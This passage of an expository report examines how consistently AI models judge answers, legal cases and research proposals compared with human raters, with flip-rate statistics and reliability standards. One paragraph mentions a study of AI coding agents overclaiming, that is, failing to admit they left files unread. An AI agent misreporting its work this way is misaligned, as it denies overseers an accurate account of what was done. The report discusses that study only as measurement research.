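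Majority voting offers a partial check on whether raters' errors are independent. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, agreement would have risen to about 78%. But it would have risen to 77% if everyone, including the researchers, made the same mistake on 10% of pairs, so a comparison with researchers cannot reveal mistakes that the researchers share.

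### The human ceiling

An AI judge that is always right will still disagree with a human rater whenever the rater is wrong. If the rater is right on 89% of pairs, this judge will match the rater on 89%. A judge exactly as accurate as the rater, with independent errors, will match the rater on 81%. A score of 85% is therefore close to the 89% ceiling, but only halfway there from the 81% expected of a judge with human accuracy.

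When raters disagree because their preferences differ, an AI judge's average rate of agreement with them cannot exceed the share who hold the most common preference. If 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a judge that always chooses A will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 52% of the time, so the judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority.

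An AI judge can reach higher agreement with a panel's majority verdict than with a single rater. If three raters are each right 89% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time. A fourth rater of the same quality would agree with that verdict 87% of the time, but with any one of the three only 81% of the time. A fair test must therefore also score each person against a panel that excludes them.

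In a study by He and colleagues, whether GPT-4 appeared to outperform human raters depended on how the humans' agreement was measured. Volunteers rated how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, and the agreement between them was 0.69 (Krippendorff's alpha). GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was higher, at 0.75. But when the researchers compared each volunteer with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.78.

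Looking only at disputed items can mislead even after this correction. In ratings of code summaries, He and colleagues put one of the three human raters in the AI judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. Like the AI judge, that rater appeared to outperform humans, because selecting for disagreement guaranteed that the other two would do badly.

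## How often an AI judge contradicts itself

Random word choice and rounding on the provider's servers can make an AI judge reverse its verdict on the same two answers. Changes that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, the wording of the instructions or a few spelling mistakes, can also affect its judgment. The size of each effect depends heavily on the judge and on how close the answers are.

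### Fifty runs on close pairs

Yagubyan's two judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The 29 pairs of answers came from GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o, on tasks that ranged from coding and mathematics to ethics and role play. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and also scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but rates varied widely between questions. The median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight questions. But each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on a reasoning task. GPT-4o-mini was least stable on coding and perfectly stable on ethics, where GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27%. These differences between subjects may be due to chance, because each subject had only two to four questions.

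The paired answers received similar scores, averaging 9.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 9.4 for GPT-4o. A judge's score for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points from run to run, more than the average gap between the two answers (0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other). Many flips were therefore between answers of nearly equal quality.

The two judges' usual verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51). In three of the seven mismatches, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. Both judges come from the same company, so models from different developers may agree at a different rate.

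Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first, citing answer A's wins on 21 of the 29 questions (72%). GPT-4.1-mini chose answer A on 17 (59%), which chance could easily explain. But Yagubyan also defines answer A as the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, and describes the answer order as random from run to run. If A always means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the 72% shows that the model favoured its own answers, not the first position. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of the result.

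This ambiguity affects the flip rate too. If the order changed between runs, the judges did not receive identical input, and some of the 13.6% comes from the change in order.

### From flip rates to disagreement between runs

A flip rate of 14%, as in the earlier example, means that two runs disagree 24% of the time. More generally, if a judge has a flip rate of f on a question with two possible verdicts, either run may be the one that departs from the usual verdict, so

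disagreement between two runs = 2f(1 − f)

When f is small, this is almost twice the flip rate. The two rates are equal only at 0% and 50%.

The formula applies to each question separately, so putting the average flip rate of 13.6% into it gives a figure that is too high, 23.5%. For example, if one question has a flip rate of zero and another has 27.2%, their average flip rate is 13.6%, but their average disagreement is 19.8%. In Yagubyan's data, 14 questions had an average flip rate of 2.9% and the other 15 had 23.6%. This split lowers the estimate to at most 21%, or 23% if ties are as common as possible. The disagreement also cannot be lower than the average flip rate, 13.6%.

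Two runs of these judges would therefore agree on between 77% and 86% of the questions. Yagubyan compares a consistency of 86% with the 81% agreement among MT-Bench's human raters, but the 81% should be compared with the agreement between two runs.

Ties also explain why a flip rate can exceed 50%, because they add a third possible verdict. With only two, the more common verdict would appear in at least half of the runs. On GPT-4.1-mini's worst question, no verdict appeared in more than 44% of the runs, and two runs chosen at random would have disagreed at least 60% of the time.

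### Random choice of words

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 1, the model follows the probabilities it has calculated, and at 0 it always chooses the most probable word. Many AI judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, so one unusual word early on can lead to a different argument and a different winner.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced Yagubyan's flip rates from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining flips may come from the order of the answers rather than the provider's servers, if that order still changed between runs. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50%, about what a random order would produce if the model always chose the answer in the same position.

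*Rating Roulette* found even less consistency in three open models, which judged MT-Bench conversations three times each under the same settings. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Even if all the remaining cases split two to one, two runs picked at random would disagree 26% of the time.

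Alpha was much higher, at 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, when the same models decided whether a summary was faithful to its source. This task gives only slight support to the paper's conclusion that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate. With sampling off, balanced accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average single run, and Llama's accuracy varied by more than that from run to run. The loss was larger only when compared with a majority vote over three runs.

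Some small AI judges almost always give the same answer the same score. Tiwari had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet LLaMA's scores were on average 23 points higher than the human raters', and Qwen's 10 points higher. Their correlations with the human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34. Averaging repeated scores from these judges would have corrected almost none of the error.

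### Variation at temperature 0

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A calculator that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of such sums. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after that word may differ as well.

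Some models also send each word through only a few of their many internal networks, and the choice of networks can depend on the other requests in the batch. Ayyagari (2026) lists these mechanisms and differences in hardware as likely causes in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, but could not test them without access to the provider's systems.

Ayyagari measured their combined effect. Four judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer ten times, at temperature 0 and with the answers in the same order. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 5.2% on Arena-Hard and 9.7% on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were only about 0.1% and 0.2%, respectively. Ayyagari calls these figures flip rates, but they already measure disagreement between pairs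 of runs, so they need no conversion.

Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from reusing stored replies, so some replies may be copies of earlier ones. The true rates of self-contradiction could therefore be higher, and Haiku's near-perfect consistency may partly result from this reuse.

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. All ten runs ranked the same five models at the top. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

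Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a much higher rate of self-contradiction for GPT-4.1. The model compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 requests from a newer version of Arena-Hard. It judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie. Rerunning the same setup at temperature 0 changed the outcome on 21.2% of requests. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100.

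Several features of this test raise the figure. The two models were about equally good, an outcome could change if either of its two verdicts did, and a move from a win to a tie counted as a change. For requests that a separate run had scored as an exact tie, the outcome changed on a rerun 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for requests with the largest margins.

GPT-4.1 repeated its verdicts much more consistently when Yorke asked for them without reasoning. Between 2.0% and 7.0% of outcomes changed, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% when it reasoned first, probably because tiny rounding differences have many more chances to alter a long piece of reasoning. But ties also rose from 18.5% of outcomes in the default setup to 43.5%. The judge was therefore more consistent partly because it picked a winner less often, and its short verdicts weren't necessarily better.

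### Newer judges

Newer judges are often more consistent, but consistency varies with the task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether AI coding agents had admitted to leaving files unread. The judge classified 774 of the agents' reports eight times each, and all eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of them. About 2.3% of verdicts differed from the majority, so two runs would disagree on roughly 3% to 4% of reports. The judge had a list of the files each agent had not opened, which made the question fairly clear-cut.

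In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), repeating earlier requests changed 7 of 1,152 scores from GPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 from Claude Opus 4.5. These rates, all about 1% or less, probably understate the variation, because the researchers repeated only the requests whose replies they had reused from a pilot. They had also changed the form of the request, which may account for some of the changed scores.

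*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports much less consistency. The language model Luna gave the same verdict in 71 of 82 repeated gradings, a disagreement rate of 13%. With so few gradings, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 22%. Jev, a specialised grading model that returns a probability, was more consistent. On answers to chemistry questions, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once in five passes, all on cases where its probability was close to 50%.

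### The order of the answers

Swapping the order of two answers changes some verdicts, but rerunning the judge without the swap would have changed some of them anyway. *Reliability without Validity* measured both effects at temperature 0, with response caching turned off. The results below are for JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Flip rate on reruns | Disagreement between two reruns | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers |
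|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.4% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| GLM-5 | 8.1% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.3% | 2.1% | 36.7% |

The paper calls its rerun figure Krippendorff's alpha, but the numbers are consistent with raw agreement between runs, and they are treated as raw agreement in the third column. Disagreement is close to twice the flip rate, as expected from the formula when flip rates are low.

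For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, swapping the order of the answers changed no more verdicts than running the judge again, so there is no sign that order affected them. GPT-5.4 changed somewhat more verdicts after a swap than after a rerun. The researchers had turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the models might behave differently in normal use.

Qwen 3 8B is the extreme case. It changed only 2% of its verdicts when the answers stayed in the same order, but more than a third when they were swapped. If the order were random on every run, half of all pairs of runs would show the answers in different orders, and Qwen would contradict itself in about 19% of pairs.

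### The wording of the prompt

Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and tried both versions on ten questions, with 20 runs per version. The majority verdict differed between versions in five of 20 cases (25%), counting each judge separately. Chance could have caused some of these differences on the closest questions, and Yagubyan did not repeat the original wording to see how many majorities would have changed anyway.

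Yorke compared the effect of changing the judge's instructions with the variation between unchanged reruns. One alternative set of instructions told GPT-4.1 to put factual and technical accuracy ahead of helpfulness. Outcomes changed on 26.9% of requests, but unchanged reruns of the two setups altered about 20%, so the new criteria accounted for only 6.7 points. Telling the judge that the requests were about coding added 3.8 points over reruns, even though almost half of them were about mathematics. Both effects would have looked much larger if rerun variation had been ignored.

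Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect. It changed 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 percentage points more than reruns alone. Most of these changes turned a win or loss into a tie, which happened on 31.4% of requests, while the winner reversed on only 4.0%. These instructions also dropped the requirement that the judge write its own answer first and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

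Only 26.4% of requests had the same outcome in all 17 runs of Yorke's eight setups. A developer who changes a judge's instructions between two tests therefore cannot assume that a different verdict means the model has changed.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that subtle variations in the prompt changed how models interpreted legal texts.

### Spelling mistakes and informal text

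Errors in the text under review can change a verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, AI judges read 3,822 passages about two named people, each paired with a question that invited a stereotype. For example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judges decided whether each passage leaned towards one person or neither on its question. The researchers then added typing errors, used informal spelling, removed punctuation, or did all three.

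At the level of error they consider realistic, the combined errors changed 12.3% of verdicts by Llama 3.1 8B, 6.3% by Qwen3 8B, 2.1% by GPT-5.4 and 1.8% by Gemma 4 12B. Whether that level is realistic is debatable, since the combined errors altered almost half of the words. Typing errors alone affected about 27% of words and changed between 1.2% and 10.7% of verdicts.

These flip rates compare clean text with altered text, so the formula for reruns does not apply to them. The three open models always took the most probable word, so the added errors probably caused their flips. GPT-5.4 ran on OpenAI's servers, and the study reports no rerun on clean text, so some or all of its 2% flip rate may be ordinary variation between runs. Its rate was also nearly the same for every kind of error, from missing punctuation to the full combination, which fits that explanation.

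The changes were sometimes systematic. With typing errors in the passage, Llama switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and in the opposite direction only twice. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24. Typing errors thus biased Llama, the weakest judge, and averaging over many passages with typing errors would not remove that bias.

### Appeals that divided human judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested older models on 500 US federal appeals that judges had decided two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each appeal into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names so that the models would be less likely to recognise the case. Each model then decided each case 20 times at temperature 0.

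A case counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers named a different winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. o1 was unstable on 28% of a 50-case sample, although its temperature was fixed at 1.

These figures are higher than flip rates, the share of cases on which two runs would disagree, because they count a case as unstable if even one of its 20 runs differs from the rest. A case with only a 5% chance of the rarer answer on each run would count as unstable in 64% of such tests. Gemini's 50.4% implies a flip rate between 5% and 27%, compared with 4% to 23% for GPT-4o and 1% to 6% for Claude. The true rates for Gemini and GPT-4o are probably towards the lower end, because both had a disproportionate number of cases with very few dissenting answers.

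A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found no unsound legal analysis in them. The models had weighed the arguments differently between runs. In a case about commercial speech, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and each of the three main models reached both conclusions in different runs. The summaries may have made the cases closer than they were in court, because o1 had instructions to present both sides equally strongly.

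The unstable cases were mostly different for each model. Only 24 of the 500 cases were unstable for all of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, compared with about 12 expected if their instabilities were unrelated. So a case's difficulty explains only a small part of whether a model will contradict itself on it.

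## AI models and people on the same cases

Comparing a judge's disagreement rate with an AI model's can mislead if they decided different cases, because one set may have been harder. A few researchers have avoided this problem by giving people and models the same material.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal came from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Legally, only the lower court's treatment of precedent should have affected the decision.

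Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

The evidence that sympathy swayed the judges is stronger than the evidence that precedent did not. Splitting the 31 judges by precedent leaves about 15 in each group, and chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 35 percentage points between groups that small. Precedent could therefore have influenced quite a few judges without the experiment detecting it.

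The experiment also tells us more about bias than about noise, since sympathy may have moved every judge in the same direction.

### An injured passenger

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), is better evidence about consistency. In the case it used, a passenger is hurt in a crash while getting a lift from a friend, and the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies (summarised in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*). The versions differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule names the deciding fact in advance, such as the place of the accident, while a standard calls for judgment, for example about which place has the closest connection to the dispute.

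GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while 61 federal judges did so about half the time. If the judges were right half the time on every version of the case, two judges who read the same version would have disagreed half the time, which is the highest rate possible in a large group of judges. With a sample of 61, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the judges' true success rate was far below GPT-5's.

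The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard. Reasonable people can differ about how to apply a standard, so some of the judges' "errors" under it may have been legitimate discretion, but discretion can't explain their errors under the rule.

Posner does not conclude that AI models make better judges. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. AI models learn from what he calls the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges publish, which may not be their actual reasons. On this view, an experienced judge who departs from a rule may be responding to something important that the rule leaves out. A Washington Post extract in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From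 Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' behaviour may reflect fallibility or superior wisdom, or that the two may be the same thing.

This defence works better for the war crimes appeal than for the car accident. In the war crimes case, the judges leaned towards the sympathetic defendant, as they would if they shared a sense of justice that the law had failed to capture. In the accident case they were split, and two judges who give opposite answers to the same question can't both be improving on the law in the same way. Posner has another reason for keeping human judges that doesn't depend on their being wiser. When a case could go either way, he would rather have a person make the choice, so that others can argue about it.

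Both experiments tested whether judges and models would apply existing law to stated facts. Courts also have to decide what words mean. In an example from Posner's lecture, a federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for this kind of work in judges' chambers. Their argument is supported by the earlier finding that small changes in a prompt altered models' readings of legal texts. GPT-5's perfect record on choosing the applicable law is therefore weak evidence about how it would interpret a disputed word.

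### A bench of models

If one AI model always gives the same answer and another always gives the opposite answer, each is perfectly consistent, but a court that used both would be badly divided.

*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study in which something similar happened. Rizner and Matthew Krzus, who published it as a working paper of the legal software company Filevine, collected 158,388 recommendations from five models on cases where someone had made a contract and then found a more profitable opportunity. They could break the contract and fully compensate the other party for the loss. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with this because they regard a contract as an option to perform or pay. Others regard a contract as a promise and object to breaking it even if the other party is fully compensated.

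| Model | Advised breaking the contract | Change when acting as the client's attorney |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | −21.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | +24.4 points |

All five models correctly calculated that breaking the contract became worthwhile at about $2,001. Rizner suggests that they differed in their norms rather than their arithmetic.

Grant rates usually give only a range for how often two judges disagree, but GPT-5's disagreement rates are exact because it always advised breach. It disagreed with Opus in the 96.1% of cases where Opus advised against breach, and with Gemini in 28.7% of cases. Opus and Gemini must have disagreed on between 67% and 75% of cases. The average across the three pairs is 64% to 67%, compared with 27% to 52% for New York judges deciding Chinese asylum claims. These three models include both extremes. The average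 for all five models cannot exceed 60%, because at most six of the ten pairs can disagree about any one case.

The range is also wider than that of New York's asylum judges, whose grant rates ran from 2.6% to 92.4%. That court has dozens of judges, and a group that large would normally have a wider range than a group of five.

These results don't show that AI models are generally more divided than judges, for two reasons. Rizner and Krzus chose a question on which legal scholars themselves disagree, while asylum judges have a statute to apply. Their scenarios were also variations on a single dilemma, so a model that leans one way on it could give nearly the same answer throughout. Asylum claims vary much more in strength, and even a strict judge will see some that are hard to refuse. A fairer comparison would give the contract scenarios to a group of lawyers, which the study did not do.

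Level noise makes up about three-quarters of the noise variance among the three models, using the calculation from the worked grid, compared with about 40% among the sentencing judges in the national survey.

GPT-5 and Opus were also very stable. GPT-5 never changed its answer, and two runs of Opus on the same case would have disagreed at most 7.5% of the time, even if its rare recommendations to breach were random. Gemini may have been less stable. Its 71.3% could mean that it gave the same answer every time it saw a given case, or that its answers varied randomly on every case, which would have made two runs disagree 41% of the time.

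Running Opus a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of its verdict but would not show that GPT-5 gave the opposite one. A firm that relies on a single model will therefore not see this kind of noise.

The models also reacted differently to the same instruction. If the changes in the table apply to the rates beside them, acting as the client's attorney would raise Opus's rate to about 28% and lower Gemini's to about 50%. Other effects were more uniform across models. When the contract stated what a party would owe for breaking it, recommendations to breach rose by 8.9 points on average. The legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had found the same tendency in people, who treat such a clause as permission to breach.

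Rizner recommends that parties who expect to use AI agree in advance on a "model of record". This would settle which model's answer applies, but that answer could still be wrong.

### Support for disabled people

Polish disability boards decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care. A favourable decision can bring the family substantial help, for instance when a parent has to give up paid work to provide the care. The decision depends on whether the person can meet their "basic life needs" unaided, a phrase the assessors have to interpret.

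In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave the same fictional cases to 35 clinicians and seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cases described people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. Each clinician judged ten cases, while each model judged two versions of all ten, three times each.

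| Evaluators | Average number of cases granted support, out of ten | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 3.57 | 2.68 |
| 18 physicians | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| 17 psychologists | 5.35 | 2.21 |

On average, the models granted support about as often as the physicians did, and less often than the psychologists. The physicians and psychologists had rated the people's ability to function about equally, so they seem to have disagreed about what the ratings implied. Interviews supported this explanation. Most physicians took basic life needs to mean activities such as eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists also included emotional needs, relationships and communication. Only two of the seven models mentioned such needs, mainly as a way to stay safe or ask for necessities.

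Wodziński and colleagues call the physicians' narrower reading reductionist, and the World Health Organization's framework for assessing disability supports this criticism because it includes taking part in everyday life. But the physicians can point to the Polish regulations, which refer to an "impairment of bodily function". A board that used one of these models for a second opinion would often get the physicians' interpretation again, and might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

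Models and physicians had similar averages, but members of each group differed widely. If the numbers of grants follow a bell curve, two physicians would typically differ by 2.3 cases in ten, two psychologists by 2.5 and two sets of model answers by 3.0. As with judges' grant rates, these gaps are only the minimum disagreement. The models were therefore no more uniform than the clinicians, although seven models are too few to show that they were less uniform.

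The evidence that models and psychologists differ is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.003 suggests, because the test appears to treat 42 sets of answers from seven models as if they came from 42 independent evaluators.

The paper's main claim about inconsistency, that the evaluators' decisions did not match their descriptions, is harder to accept. Wodziński and colleagues base it on finding no significant relationship, among either people or models, between ratings of functioning and the number of cases granted support. But this comparison seems to use each evaluator's totals. Suppose two clinicians both grant support to the four people they rate lowest, but one rates everyone higher. Each clinician's decisions would follow their own ratings perfectly, yet the totals would show no relationship.

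Two irrelevant changes had no significant effect on either group. One put a person's difficulties at the start of the description instead of spreading them throughout, and the other replaced a neutral or happy photograph with an unhappy one.

### Choosing between research proposals

No rule determines which of two research proposals is better. TASTE tests this kind of judgment on 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues found that the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of the pairs. Experienced AI safety researchers score an estimated 77%.

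Even the 60% could be largely luck, because the best of 19 guessing models would typically score about 60% on a test of this length. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. Longer reasoning raised its score by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both formats.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance. Scores on 92 pairs have a margin of error of about ten points, so these results are poor evidence for ranking the models against each other.

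People found the task hard too. Ten researchers took part, and four of them read each group of proposals. Working alone, they agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Each then discussed the proposals with another researcher and revised their scores. In recordings of these discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Discussion can easily correct a misreading, but it may not settle the other two kinds of disagreement.

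After the discussions, agreement reached 68% on pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident. For the test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments in which the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The 77% figure depends on both this selection and the estimation method. To cover more pairs, they often compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another researcher's score for the second. When they used only researchers who had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement, but on just 50 pairs.

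The comparison also favoured the researchers because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. When a reader raised this objection, Baig and colleagues accepted it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Comparing models with researchers who work alone would require those researchers' original scores on the same 92 pairs. The 53% figure cannot be used instead, because it includes many closer choices that the test left out.

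Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to give much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, but the models gave this a lot of weight anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. That is only about three pairs, but it suggests that part of the gap between the models and the researchers can be corrected.

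Models make much better research decisions when experiments can show whether those decisions were right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight research problems. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

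AI models therefore have the clearest advantage where a rule or a measurement settles the answer. They have shown no such advantage where experts must decide what counts as a basic need or which research is worth doing, and they disagree sharply with one another on whether to break a contract. Asylum claims involve both kinds of question, because the law lists the grounds for protection but judges must use their own judgment to decide whether to believe the applicant.

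## How much consistency each use requires

A parity standard requires an AI evaluator to be only as consistent as the people it replaces, while a fitness standard requires it to be consistent enough for the decision that depends on its verdicts, regardless of how consistent those people would have been. An evaluator that is more consistent than people can therefore still be too inconsistent for its task, and one that is less consistent can still be adequate.

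### Parity

An organisation that uses human raters already tolerates their inconsistency. If an AI judge is at least as consistent and costs much less, rejecting it for missing a higher standard means paying more for human verdicts that are no more consistent. This argument for holding AI judges to the human standard assumes that the human inconsistency was acceptable, that the people and the AI judge graded the same cases, and that their errors do equal damage.

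*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for parity between an AI judge and human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the AI judge each agree with the remaining people, with a small allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed.

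*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead swaps one human label on each item for the AI judge's and checks how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by up to a tenth, so the test allows a larger drop in alpha when the human raters agree less. The limit is 0.01 when their alpha is 0.9 and 0.06 when it is 0.4. AI judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each used its best prompt.

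Other developers compare the percentages directly. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, the grader agreed with people on 96.2% of criteria, and people agreed with each other on 99.8%. The *MKA* grader is much further from parity because it disagreed with people 19 times as often as they disagreed with each other, compared with 1.2 times as often for the *GDPval* grader. Yet most users would rather have a grader that contradicts experts on 4% of verdicts than on 34%. Parity depends as much on how well people do the task as on how well the grader does it.

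The human standard may also be unacceptable. Congress set up a commission to write sentencing guidelines partly because judges disagreed so much, and an AI judge that disagreed as much as they did would satisfy parity without fixing the problem. Parity may justify replacing people on the grounds that nothing would get worse, but it doesn't show that the resulting decisions are good enough. Omar and colleagues themselves recommend their test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2, a minimum that doesn't follow from parity alone.

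Showing that an AI judge is as consistent as human adjudicators also requires comparing them on the same cases. An AI judge that contradicts itself on 20% of close pairs of answers isn't necessarily more consistent than New York's asylum judges, who disagree on at least 27% of claims by Chinese applicants. The formal tests do use the same cases for both, but their results apply only to similar cases.

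The most serious objection is that an AI grader may mark every answer in a test, so its bias could affect all of them, whereas a human grader's bias affects only the answers that person marks. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, 40% of the AI grader's scores were within ten points of a human's, close to the 46.7% for pairs of humans, but the AI grader was also 6.4 points more lenient on average.

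### Fitness

*Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty* describes three bases for a medical laboratory's precision standard, in order of preference. The first is how errors affect patients' outcomes. If the laboratory cannot use that, it uses the natural variation in what the test measures, and failing that, the best precision current methods achieve.

It is hard to establish how much consistency a use requires. According to *Internal quality control*, laboratories usually base their standards on natural variation because the effect of an error on patient care is difficult to establish. *Analytical Sigma metrics* warns that a standard can be so strict that no method on the market meets it. A standard for AI judges could likewise rule out every available evaluator, including people. The developer would then have to stop relying on a single evaluator's verdict, or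 accept an AI judge that is as consistent as people, knowing that it falls short of the standard.

Psychologists have rough thresholds, which vary by use, for reliability, the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences, as in the intraclass correlation. *We need to talk about reliability* gives a minimum of 0.7 for basic research and 0.9 for important decisions, with 0.95 as adequate. Even at 0.9, the typical error is almost a third of the standard deviation of the scores. For studies of groups, *A standard for test reliability in group research* cites the view that raising reliability much beyond 0.8 is often a waste of money because it hardly changes the results.

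Yagubyan found that single scores had a reliability of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Averaging seven runs of the first judge or three of the second would raise this to 0.9, by the usual formula for repeated measurements. But that reliability would mean only that the judge would give about the same average again. Thresholds such as 0.9 are also conventions, so it is better to work out what each use needs.

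### Ranking two models

Suppose that an AI judge compares two models' answers to 500 questions, once each, and each model wins about half. The standard error of the win rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points

so a model needs to win more than about 54.4% of the comparisons before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

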